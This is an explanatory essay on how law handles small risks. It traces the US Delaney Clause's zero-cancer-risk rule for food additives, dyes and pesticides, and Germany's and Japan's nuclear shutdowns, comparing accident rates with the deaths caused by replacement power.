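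## Food additives: a law that allowed no cancer risk

In 1958 the US Congress wrote the bridge premise into law for cancer. The Delaney Clause, part of that year's Food Additives Amendment, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960. Both clauses apply regardless of dose. If a chemical gives rats tumours when it makes up 4 per cent of their diet, manufacturers may not add even a trace of it to food.

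James Delaney, a New York congressman, had led a two-year inquiry into chemicals in food. The FDA opposed his clause, and the bill that a House committee reported in July 1958 did not contain it, according to a legislative history in the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). Delaney persuaded the committee to add the clause about two weeks later, just before the House debated the bill. The committee apparently agreed because it wanted his support.

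The clause covers only cancer. For other kinds of harm, the FDA must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from the intended use, and it can consider how much of the additive people will eat. A dye that damages rats' livers at high doses may therefore be legal at low ones.

### Why Congress trusted no dose

Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, gave Congress the main reason for the colour clause in 1960. He testified that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, and the D.C. Circuit quoted his testimony at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Under this reasoning, a small dose might be harmless, but no one could verify that it was. Flemming added that people already take in some carcinogens they can't avoid, which he saw as a reason not to add more. He promised that if scientists learned to set safe doses, his department would ask Congress for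 permission to use them.

Animal tests could not easily show that an additive carried no cancer risk. Suppose an additive would give cancer to one person in 10,000 over a lifetime. That would be 18,000 cases among the 180 million Americans of 1960. But if rats are as sensitive as people, a test on 100 rats at the same dose would produce an average of 0.01 cancers, so researchers would almost certainly see none. They therefore feed the rats far more than any person would eat and use the result to estimate the risk at ordinary doses. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose, even a small amount carries some risk, but if the chemical has a threshold below which it causes no cancer, small amounts are safe.

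In 1987 the D.C. Circuit reported that whether a carcinogen has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer, depends on the chemical. Chemicals that start a cancer seem to have no threshold, while those that only promote its growth seem to have one. So Flemming was probably right about some carcinogens and wrong about others.

### Two dyes and a peanut

In August 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for very small risks. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Using cautious assumptions, a panel of government scientists had estimated that users' lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA relied on the doctrine of *de minimis*, under which the law does not concern itself with trifles, and proposed to treat any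 lifetime risk below one in a million as no risk. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They compared the risks to that of eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which carries a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. Spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington carries the same risk, because Denver gets more cosmic radiation. But the judges ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had given the agency discretion over every danger except cancer. The House committee had considered and rejected proposals to let the agency permit minute amounts of carcinogens. The judges wrote that if the rule had bad results, the FDA should ask Congress to change it.

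A risk that is negligible for each person may not be negligible for a country. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used the dyes throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01 for the orange dye and about 27 for the red dye (one every two or three years). For a dye at the FDA's proposed limit of one in a million, it would have been 240. These are upper estimates, and few people would have used either dye so much, but choosing a limit still means deciding how many cases to accept.

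The judges also noticed that the clause could make products more dangerous. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that the FDA is free to approve but that is poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress in 1960.

### How the ban grew

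The cosmetics industry told the court that scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958, but that by 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. Researchers had tested more of what was in food during those twenty years, but the food had not become more dangerous. Only some of their discoveries were good reasons for a ban, since the industry's list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein. The judges thought a separate exemption for ingredients "generally recognized" as safe might protect such foods, and that Congress would step in if it did not.

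Better instruments also widened the ban, because in practice "zero" meant "too little to measure", and that amount kept shrinking. Suppose a laboratory can detect one part of a carcinogen in a million parts of food. A food containing one part in a billion passes the test. If the instruments become a thousand times more sensitive, the same food fails, although eating it is exactly as safe as before.

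Regulators and courts kept the law workable by narrowing what it applied to. In a 1979 case about plastic bottles, the judges said that a little of any container will pass into the drink, and they let the FDA disregard negligible amounts. That case did not involve a known carcinogen. But in 1984 another court let the FDA approve the dye Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

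### Zero risk and negligible risk compared

The most detailed study of the clause's effects concerns pesticides. For residues on raw crops, the law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. But if processing concentrated the residue above the limit for the raw crop, as can happen when tomatoes become paste, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. The EPA's policy was then to refuse permission for the raw crop too. In 1985 the agency asked the National Research Council to study the consequences.

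The Council's committee examined 28 pesticides that the EPA knew or suspected to cause tumours. It combined the EPA's estimate of each pesticide's potency, taken from animal tests, with the amount people would swallow if every food carried the maximum legal residue. This gives an upper limit on the risk. The committee warned that a single assumption could change a result tenfold, and told readers to look at the general pattern instead of individual figures. It then compared four possible rules:

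| Rule | Foods that could trigger a ban | Estimated cancer risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | All foods | 100% |
| Zero risk | Processed foods only | 55% |
| No more than one in a million | All foods | 98% |
| No more than one in a million | Processed foods only | 35% |

Under all four rules, a pesticide that failed lost its permission for the whole crop, raw and processed.

The difference between the 98 per cent and the 55 per cent comes from the foods covered. About 45 per cent of the estimated risk came from foods with no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables, and the Delaney Clause did not apply to them. People often conclude from the two figures that a negligible-risk rule protects the public better than a zero-risk rule, but no rule can remove more risk than a zero-risk rule applied to the same foods.

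A fairer comparison is between the two rules that cover all foods. The negligible-risk rule removes 98 per cent of the risk by revoking 32 per cent of the permissions to use these pesticides. The zero-risk rule revokes the other 68 per cent to remove the last 2 per cent of the risk. The difference is this large because about 80 per cent of the risk came from ten pesticides on 15 foods. The committee expected a zero-risk rule for all foods to make plant diseases hard to control in some regions.

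The committee also found that banning a pesticide could increase the risk from those that remained legal. Many fungicides were carcinogenic and could replace one another, so revoking permissions one at a time would sometimes lead farmers to switch to a worse one. The EPA had used the clause to refuse new pesticides that were weakly carcinogenic, but had never used it to revoke permission for an old one. This protected the market for older, more dangerous products. Permissions granted before 1978 accounted for about 90 per cent of the estimated risk.

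### Congress changes the rule for pesticides

In 1988 the EPA adopted its own negligible-risk policy. An article in FoodReview predicted that many new pesticides could then come to market, while older ones that failed the new standard would lose their registration. But in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals court rejected the policy because the clause contains no exception for trivial risks, the same reason given in the dye case.

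Congress finally acted in 1996. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998), in *The Food Quality Protection Act*, describe the new standard as a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure, meaning exposure to the pesticide from all sources combined. Turner (2011) argues that this allows a cancer risk of at most one in a million, in both raw and processed food. If so, giving up zero risk made the law stricter overall, because the old clause had applied directly only to processed foods, which the Council estimated carried a fifth of the risk.

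Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* points out that the change also gave scientists a reason to look for thresholds. Under a flat ban, proof that a small dose is harmless does not change what the EPA may permit.

Congress left the Delaney Clause in force for other food additives and for colourings.

### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes, icing and some medicines. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats. The dye remained legal in food, for which the FDA had permanently approved it in 1969. In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned the FDA to apply the clause, and in January 2025 the agency agreed.

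The FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the order that revoked the approval, describes the scientific evidence. In two long feeding studies, published together in 1987, male rats developed thyroid tumours on a diet containing up to 4 per cent dye. Female rats did not, nor did mice, gerbils or dogs. The dye appears to raise the level of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. The heaviest consumers of Red No. 3 take in about 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose that had no such effect in rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, about 143 times as much, although the order gives the margin as 210.

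The FDA concluded that the dye meets the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but that it had to revoke the approval anyway. When one commenter asked it to consider alternatives to a ban, it replied that the clause gave it no discretion to do so. FDA (2025) said publicly that claims the dye puts people at risk "are not supported by the available scientific information". The IACM (2025), the trade association of colour manufacturers, stressed this finding in its response.

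The ban takes effect on 15 January 2027 for food and on 18 January 2028 for medicines that people swallow. *Costly branding rethink* (Hyslop, 2026) reports that the food date still stood in December 2026 and describes bakers facing expensive changes to their branding and packaging. The clause may have made less difference than it seems, because California had already passed its own ban on the dye in food in 2023.

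### "Safe" does not mean "risk-free"

Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. It therefore cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible.

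The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Under his opinion, OSHA had to find that the existing limit left workers at significant risk before it could set a new one. Stevens did not say exactly how large a risk had to be to count as significant. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly too small, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Only four of the nine justices, including Stevens, supported the significant-risk requirement, and one of those four did not join the passage with these examples. A fifth justice voted against the limit because he thought Congress had handed over too much of its own power.

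Requiring regulators to show a significant risk does not always favour industry. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to one death per 2,000 workers, half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA might have used the witness's estimate to defend a stricter limit. It lost because it had relied on a general policy about carcinogens instead of making a finding about benzene.

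The benzene and dye decisions are consistent because the judges were interpreting different laws. Congress required OSHA to show that a limit was needed, but banned each colouring until the FDA found it safe.

This difference still matters. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA rule that had banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, under a law against "unreasonable risk". According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the judges rejected both the EPA's legal reasoning and its use of evidence. Eight weeks later, the FDA announced a ban on the same solvent in ink for marking fruit and vegetables (FDA, 2026). Under the Delaney Clause, the agency needed only to find that methylene chloride causes cancer in laboratory animals. The ink probably exposes people to far less of the solvent than many of the industrial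 uses.

### The case for a flat rule

Defenders of the clause can point out that a colouring has little benefit to weigh against any risk. Delaney told Congress that colours have "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". He overstated this somewhat, since colours also help patients tell their pills apart. But a manufacturer can usually find another dye, and in that case the premise about safer alternatives supports a ban even when the risk is small.

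How small a risk must be to be acceptable depends on what the colour is worth. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million and treats every cancer as fatal, Red No. 19's lifetime risk of one in nine million costs each user about $1.10. Many people might not pay that much over a lifetime to have it instead of the next best red, so banning it could be reasonable if the substitute is safer. Orange No. 17's risk of one in 19 billion costs each user a twentieth of a cent. Almost any preference for that colour would outweigh this cost, as would the expense of reprinting a single label.

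A flat rule is also easy to apply. To justify its exception for the two dyes, the FDA needed risk assessments as well as the animal tests, and the D.C. Circuit noted that this was more work than following the clause. But the rule saves work only once everyone agrees that a substance causes cancer, and the National Research Council found that the clause had tied up EPA staff in long disputes over that question.

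The same rigidity makes the rule hard to lobby against. When a change of assumptions can move a risk estimate tenfold, a company with good consultants can argue that a dangerous product falls below the limit. Under the Delaney Clause, it can't win by arguing that the risk is small. This is an advantage if regulators are weak or too close to the industry, and it may be worth the loss of some harmless dyes. The clause doesn't guarantee prompt action, though. The FDA accepted the rat evidence against Red No. 3 in 1990 but didn't ban it from food until 2025.

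In *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*, Samuels argues that the clause also damages public trust, because it forces the FDA to ban products it considers safe. Consumers who hear of such a ban may reasonably conclude that the agency had been letting them eat something dangerous. Samuels wants Congress to let the FDA judge the evidence for itself.

The argument from small benefits is weaker for additives that do more than colour food. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition* asks the FDA to ban four carcinogenic solvents, including methylene chloride, which some producers use to decaffeinate coffee. Producers can also remove caffeine with water or carbon dioxide, so coffee drinkers might lose little from a ban. But if the clause applies, the FDA has to impose the ban without comparing the methods.

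## Nuclear power: residual risk and the German phase-out

In 1978 Germany's highest court ruled that a nuclear reactor could be licensed despite the risk that remains when it is well run. In 2011 the German parliament voted to close every reactor in the country. This did not contradict the court's ruling, because parliament based its decision on a claim about what could replace the reactors.

### The Kalkar judgment

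The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned the construction at Kalkar of a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more definite rules for such a dangerous reactor.

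The judges upheld the act. They held that officials may license a plant even if nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. In a passage that German lawyers still cite, they added that demanding such certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and end almost all official approval of technology. The same objection applies to the bridge premise, as the examples of lifts and stairs show.

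The judges also said that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and must be lower the more serious the possible harm. An official who accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills one person must therefore insist on a far smaller chance of an accident that empties a city. The judges gave no formula, but the break-even probability also falls as the possible loss grows, dropping to a tenth when the loss is ten times as large.

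Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, traces this reasoning from Kalkar to the 2011 phase-out. The court divides risks into unacceptable ones, which the state must prevent, and residual ones, which citizens have to tolerate. In a 2010 decision about experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the judges wrote that an apocalyptic disaster must be completely ruled out, but only by the standards of current knowledge. What counts as a residual risk can therefore change as people learn more. The Kalkar judges had already said that new developments might oblige parliament to reconsider its decision. Kersten concludes that parliament was free to reassess the risks after an accident abroad, even if nobody had found a new danger in a German reactor.

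The Kalkar reactor never started up. The state government withheld the final permits, and the site is now an amusement park.

### Two positions in one commission

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors only months before. After the accident it took eight of them off the grid and gave a commission of 17 people two months to consider the ethics of the country's energy supply. The members included scientists, former politicians, a cardinal, a bishop and the head of the chemical company BASF. The political scientist Miranda Schreurs, who was also a member, notes in her account of its work in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* (2014) that neither the nuclear industry nor the environmental groups had a seat.

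The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany’s energy transition* (2011) sets out two positions that the members held and could not reconcile. The "categorical" position is that a nuclear disaster cannot be weighed against other harms at all. Its supporters reject the usual method of multiplying the damage by its probability, and they give three main reasons:

- Engineers can calculate the probability of an accident only by assuming limits to what can go wrong, such as the maximum height of a tsunami. At Fukushima the sea exceeded the limit, so it is wrong to dismiss whatever lies beyond such limits as "residual risk".
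- People make roads and buildings safer by learning from accidents, but the worst nuclear accident would do damage that nobody could confine or assess, so society can't afford to learn in that way.
- Nobody has the authority to ask other people to bear such a disaster.

These are versions of the premises about unmeasurable risk, ruin and consent. They are much stronger than the bare claim that reactors can't be perfectly safe, though the one about ruin goes too far. Operators and regulators learned from earlier meltdowns, and even Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear power in small quantities from their rule about ruin.

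The "relativising" position starts from the fact that no large installation has zero risk. Coal, biomass, dams, wind turbines and solar panels all harm people, in different but comparable ways. Its supporters compare the options over their whole life cycles, counting both the size and the probability of each harm. The result can vary with time and place, so another country might be right to keep its reactors. They thought that in Germany in 2011, renewable energy and greater efficiency carried less risk than nuclear power. They said the same was true "to a lesser extent" of fossil fuels, provided the country met its climate targets.

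Both groups could therefore agree to close the reactors "as soon as their capacity can be replaced by less risky energy sources". The Ethics Commission pointed out that people could accept this without opposing nuclear power in principle. Schreurs writes that if no other energy sources were available, one might argue that people had to live with the risk. The joint recommendation thus applies the premise about safer alternatives. If the members had relied on the argument that perfect safety is impossible, they could hardly have let nine reactors keep running for up to a decade.

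That delay bothers Kersten, who calls the policy a "delayed acceleration" of an earlier phase-out. In the same month, a separate commission of reactor experts had found that the German plants showed "a high degree of robustness". According to Kersten, the government used the ethicists' report to justify phasing out nuclear power and the reactor experts' report to justify doing it slowly. He considers this politically convenient but constitutional. Parliament passed the law by 513 votes to 79.

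The recommendation also came with conditions. The members wrote that Germany could not simply replace the lost electricity with fossil fuels or with nuclear power bought from its neighbours. Yet they also thought the temporary closure of the eight reactors had already shown that less risky sources could replace them. The closure had shown only that Germany still had enough electricity without them. Judging whether the replacement was less risky required knowing which power stations had increased their output.

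### Perrow's normal accidents

Schreurs writes that safety standards are only as good as the imagination of the people who set them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had earlier offered an explanation of why people fail to foresee some accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

The accident at Three Mile Island started when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps came on, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened, as it was meant to, and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water poured out through the open valve. Another instrument appeared to show too much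 water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor by itself, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely spread, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A reactor has both properties, so small failures can combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them.

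Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Better management may not solve it either. Tight coupling requires operators to follow a central plan exactly, while complexity requires them to improvise, and Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are common. He compared them to dying, which is normal although each person does it only once.

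The theologian Markus Vogt draws a related lesson in *The Lessons of Chernobyl and Fukushima* (2012). He accepts that every technology has risks, but calls a technology irresponsible if it depends on people behaving perfectly. A reactor is not safe enough, for example, if it is safe only when no worker ever leaves a valve closed. Here it is the technology's supporters who make the mistake Demsetz identified, of assuming that "the people could be different".

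Perrow didn't want to ban every complex and tightly coupled system. He sorted the systems he had studied by how many people they could kill at once and how hard it would be to do without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, strictly limit shipping and research on recombinant DNA, and only improve chemical plants, airlines, mines and dams. Chemical plants are about as complex and tightly coupled as reactors, and they can also kill thousands. But the world would find it very hard to manage without chemicals, whereas there are other ways to make electricity. His case against nuclear power therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on the inevitability of accidents. His judgement of those alternatives is open to challenge, because in 1984 the usual substitute for a reactor was a coal plant, and coal smoke kills people every day even though coal plants rarely cause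 catastrophes.

The main reply to Perrow came from a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, and found organisations that ran dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. So at least some organisations combine discipline with improvisation, which Perrow had thought impossible.

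Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by going through the records of American nuclear weapons. He found a string of near misses, including several during the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Comparing carriers with reactors also favours Perrow's theory, because a carrier's crew practises thousands of real landings a year, while a reactor's crew can practise a meltdown only in a simulator.

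The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Perrow's theory implies that the accident rate is above zero, and the Berkeley researchers showed that good organisations can make it very low. Neither gives the rate itself, which a government needs when deciding on a ban.

### How often reactor cores melt

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of reactor-years, but there are several reasonable ways to count accidents.

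| What one counts | Number | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release of radioactivity (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents in which much of a core melted (the same two and Three Mile Island) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted in those three accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactors with any melted fuel, including early and experimental ones | about 10 | 1 in 2,000 |

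The bottom row includes smaller, little-remembered accidents, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. These accidents are much more useful for estimating how often fuel overheats than for estimating the chance that people living near a plant will have to leave home.

Engineers also use models to predict how often meltdowns will happen. They list the ways an accident could start, estimate how often each safeguard would fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path to a meltdown. The first large study of this kind, which Norman Rasmussen led for the American nuclear regulator in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, we would expect one such accident worldwide by now, but there have been three.

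Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the record is less damning than it looks. If the true rate were one in 20,000 and accidents were independent, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of three or more by now. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record is compatible with any rate from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300.

The three Fukushima reactors melted because of the same tsunami, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence against the model. Counting reactors instead of accidents treats them as if they were, which lowers the chance of five or more to 0.4 per cent and makes the model appear to have failed. The meltdowns do expose a weakness in modelling reactors one at a time. When a flood can disable every backup on a site at once, multiplying the separate failure probabilities gives an answer that is far too low.

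An estimate of accident risk depends as much on which accidents are included as on how they are counted. The Chernobyl reactor had no proper containment building, and no Western country used its design. After 1986, according to Schreurs, Germany's conservative parties argued on these grounds that such an accident could not happen there. That was a fair reason to put less weight on Chernobyl. But Fukushima had reactors of an American design, in a country known for careful engineering. Someone could exclude Fukushima too, since Germany has no tsunamis of that size. But every accident has particular causes, and excluding each one on that basis would leave none from which to estimate the risk.

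Germany's safety record could not settle the matter. By 2011, its reactors had run for roughly 800 reactor-years without a meltdown. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* reactor-years, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n* per reactor-year. Germany's record therefore shows only that the meltdown rate was probably below about one in 270 per reactor-year.

Schreurs uses a rate of one Chernobyl-scale accident per 10,000 years for each reactor, which agrees with the top row of the table. She calculates that with about 430 reactors in the world, this means one big accident every 25 years, which is the time between Chernobyl and Fukushima. The match is partly luck, because a single interval is very weak evidence of a rate. For Germany's 17 reactors, the same rate means one accident in about 590 years, or a 1.7 per cent chance over ten years of operation. Closing them removes only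 that part of the danger. Kersten notes that 143 nuclear plants across Europe left Germans with some residual risk whatever their parliament decided.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, compiled the most widely used comparison of energy sources. It gives deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

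| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Brown coal (lignite) | 32.7 |
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, spread over about 97,000 terawatt-hours. The stress and disruption of the evacuation caused nearly all the Fukushima deaths. The Chernobyl number is disputed because most of the possible deaths are from cancers that nobody can distinguish from other cancers. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Using 4,000 instead of 433 raises the nuclear figure to about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour. Vogt cites a Russian-led study that put the deaths at about a million, an estimate that most radiation scientists reject. That estimate would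 raise the nuclear figure to about 10, which is still less than half the figure for coal.

By this measure, a reactor is far safer than a coal plant on any estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, and about as safe as a wind farm on the lower estimates. Replacing nuclear power with wind and solar would change the number of deaths very little, while replacing it with coal would cause many more.

An average death rate can still hide things people have good reason to care about. Most of the hydropower deaths come from one disaster, the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China, after which about 171,000 people died. Without it, hydropower would be about as safe as wind. Death counts also leave out much of the damage from a nuclear accident, including abandoned towns and farmland. Supporters of the categorical position would say that past deaths are a poor guide to the worst possible accident, since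 it hasn't happened yet. That is true, and it is a reason to give rare disasters extra weight, but someone still has to say how much.

### What replaced Germany's reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the fullest study of the closures, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) examined the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power station would produce under given conditions. They then ran it with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. Simply comparing the years before and after would have mixed that effect with changes in demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power.

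On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 terawatt-hours, gas 8.3 and net imports 10.2. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions by 36 million tonnes a year and wholesale electricity prices by about 4 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. That is about 21 deaths for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear output, not far below Ritchie's figure for coal.

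They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Deaths account for $8.7 billion of this, with each life valued at $7.9 million. When they instead estimated the deaths from air-quality monitors near the power stations, the figure was $4.3 billion. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that it extends the data to 2019 and finds the same pattern.

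The closures lowered the risk of accidents and left less waste to store. The working paper uses estimates from earlier research to value these benefits at about $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion on assumptions far more pessimistic than usual.

The break-even formula gives a rough check on that conclusion. The working paper cites an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion. This calculation uses the higher figure as the loss and ignores the small difference between euros and dollars. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, the ten closed reactors would have needed a combined 0.4 per cent chance of such an accident each year, or one in 2,500 per reactor. To justify €8 billion, each would have needed a chance of about one in 940. The worldwide record is one large release in 10,000 reactor-years, so the German reactors would have to have been between four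 and eleven times as dangerous as the average, which few people believed.

Caution about large losses narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Buchak's rule squares the probability that all goes well, which makes a small chance of disaster count about double. Even then, the reactors would need to have been two to five times as dangerous as average to justify the phase-out. An accident ten times as costly as Fukushima would change the result if it were as likely as the large releases have been. No such accident has occurred, though a release upwind of a big European city might cost nearly that much.

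The Ethics Commission's recommendation depended on a less risky replacement for nuclear power, but for the first several years the main replacement was coal. By the commission's own standard, Germany probably closed the first eight reactors too soon.

### What defenders of the phase-out say

German coal plants did not burn more after 2011, as defenders of the phase-out can point out, but they would have burned less if the reactors had kept running. According to Jarvis and colleagues, coal output was roughly flat between 2010 and 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts. Germany also exported more electricity at the end of the period than at the start. The study compares these outcomes with what would have happened without the phase-out, when the new wind and solar power would have pushed coal output down.

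A better objection is that the phase-out caused some of the growth in wind and solar power. Kersten reports that opponents of nuclear power believe nobody will make a serious effort to develop alternatives while reactors remain an option. In the economists' model, Germany has the same amount of renewable power with or without the closures. If the closures caused some of the growth, the model overstates their cost. But they would have to have caused about 53 terawatt-hours a year of additional renewable electricity to cancel the effect completely. That seems unlikely, because Germany was already committed to renewable energy. It had guaranteed prices for wind and solar producers since about 2000, and according to Schreurs, the 2010 plan that extended the reactors' lives also set a target of 80 per cent renewable electricity by 2050.

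Others think the study's question is too narrow. The energy researcher Mark Delucchi told Grist, for *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, that it matters more how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long term, after it has given up fossil fuels entirely. If all the coal plants are going to close anyway, the deaths will end with the transition, while the nuclear waste will remain dangerous for thousands of years. This strengthens the case for an eventual phase-out, but not for closing reactors before coal plants, since closing the coal plants first would have led to the same energy system with fewer deaths.

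Many defenders of the phase-out did not want coal to replace nuclear power. Vogt insisted in 2012 that the phase-out must not increase reliance on fossil fuels, and called for lower consumption and heavy investment in renewable energy. He also argued that nuclear power looked cheap only because the public carried its risks. Germany capped compulsory insurance at €2.5 billion, less than 1 per cent of even the lower estimate of Fukushima's cost. He is right about insurance, but a fully insured operator would pay a premium based on the probability of an accident, so the argument still depends on the accident rate.

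Part of the estimated climate cost is also doubtful. The European Union caps the total greenhouse gas emissions of its power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have meant fewer in other countries. However, climate damage made up only $1.8 billion of the original $12 billion estimate, and the cap does not protect people downwind of German coal plants from air pollution.

Critics of the phase-out exaggerate too. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the closures and says that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity until 2023. Jarvis and colleagues found that hard coal replaced a little over half of the lost electricity in the years they studied, and gas and imports supplied much of the rest.

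### Cold winters in Japan

Japan closed its reactors far more abruptly than Germany did. They had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the accident, and by late 2013 all of them were idle. Utilities bought imported coal, oil and gas instead, and in some regions electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how the higher prices affected people's health. Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had relied more on nuclear power than others. The economists measured how much electricity use fell as prices rose, then checked whether cold weather became more deadly where prices had risen most, since people who can't afford heating are more likely to die of heart and lung disease. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and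 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600. They did not count deaths from air pollution.

The economists concluded that closing the reactors had killed more people than the accident. They compared their estimate with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation and a much smaller number of expected cancers. The official count of evacuation deaths later rose above 2,300, which is between the estimate for the cities and the figure for the whole country.

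Whichever number is larger, the shutdown should be judged by how many deaths from future accidents it prevented, because closing the other reactors could not undo the accident that had already happened. At a rate of one large release in 10,000 reactor-years, about 50 reactors running for four years would have had a 2 per cent chance of another accident. If that accident had killed 2,300 people, the shutdown prevented about 46 deaths on average. Japanese regulators had reason to think the risk was higher, because they had just discovered how badly they had misjudged tsunamis. But even at ten times the rate, the expected number of deaths prevented would be about 460.

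An opponent of nuclear power could also blame the winter deaths on the reactors. A country that relies on them may have to shut them all down after one bad accident, and the sudden rise in prices is then a consequence of having built them. This is a reasonable argument against building reactors in the first place, but a government that already has them could inspect the plants one by one and restart the safest, or help poor households with their heating bills.

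### Phase-outs and reversals

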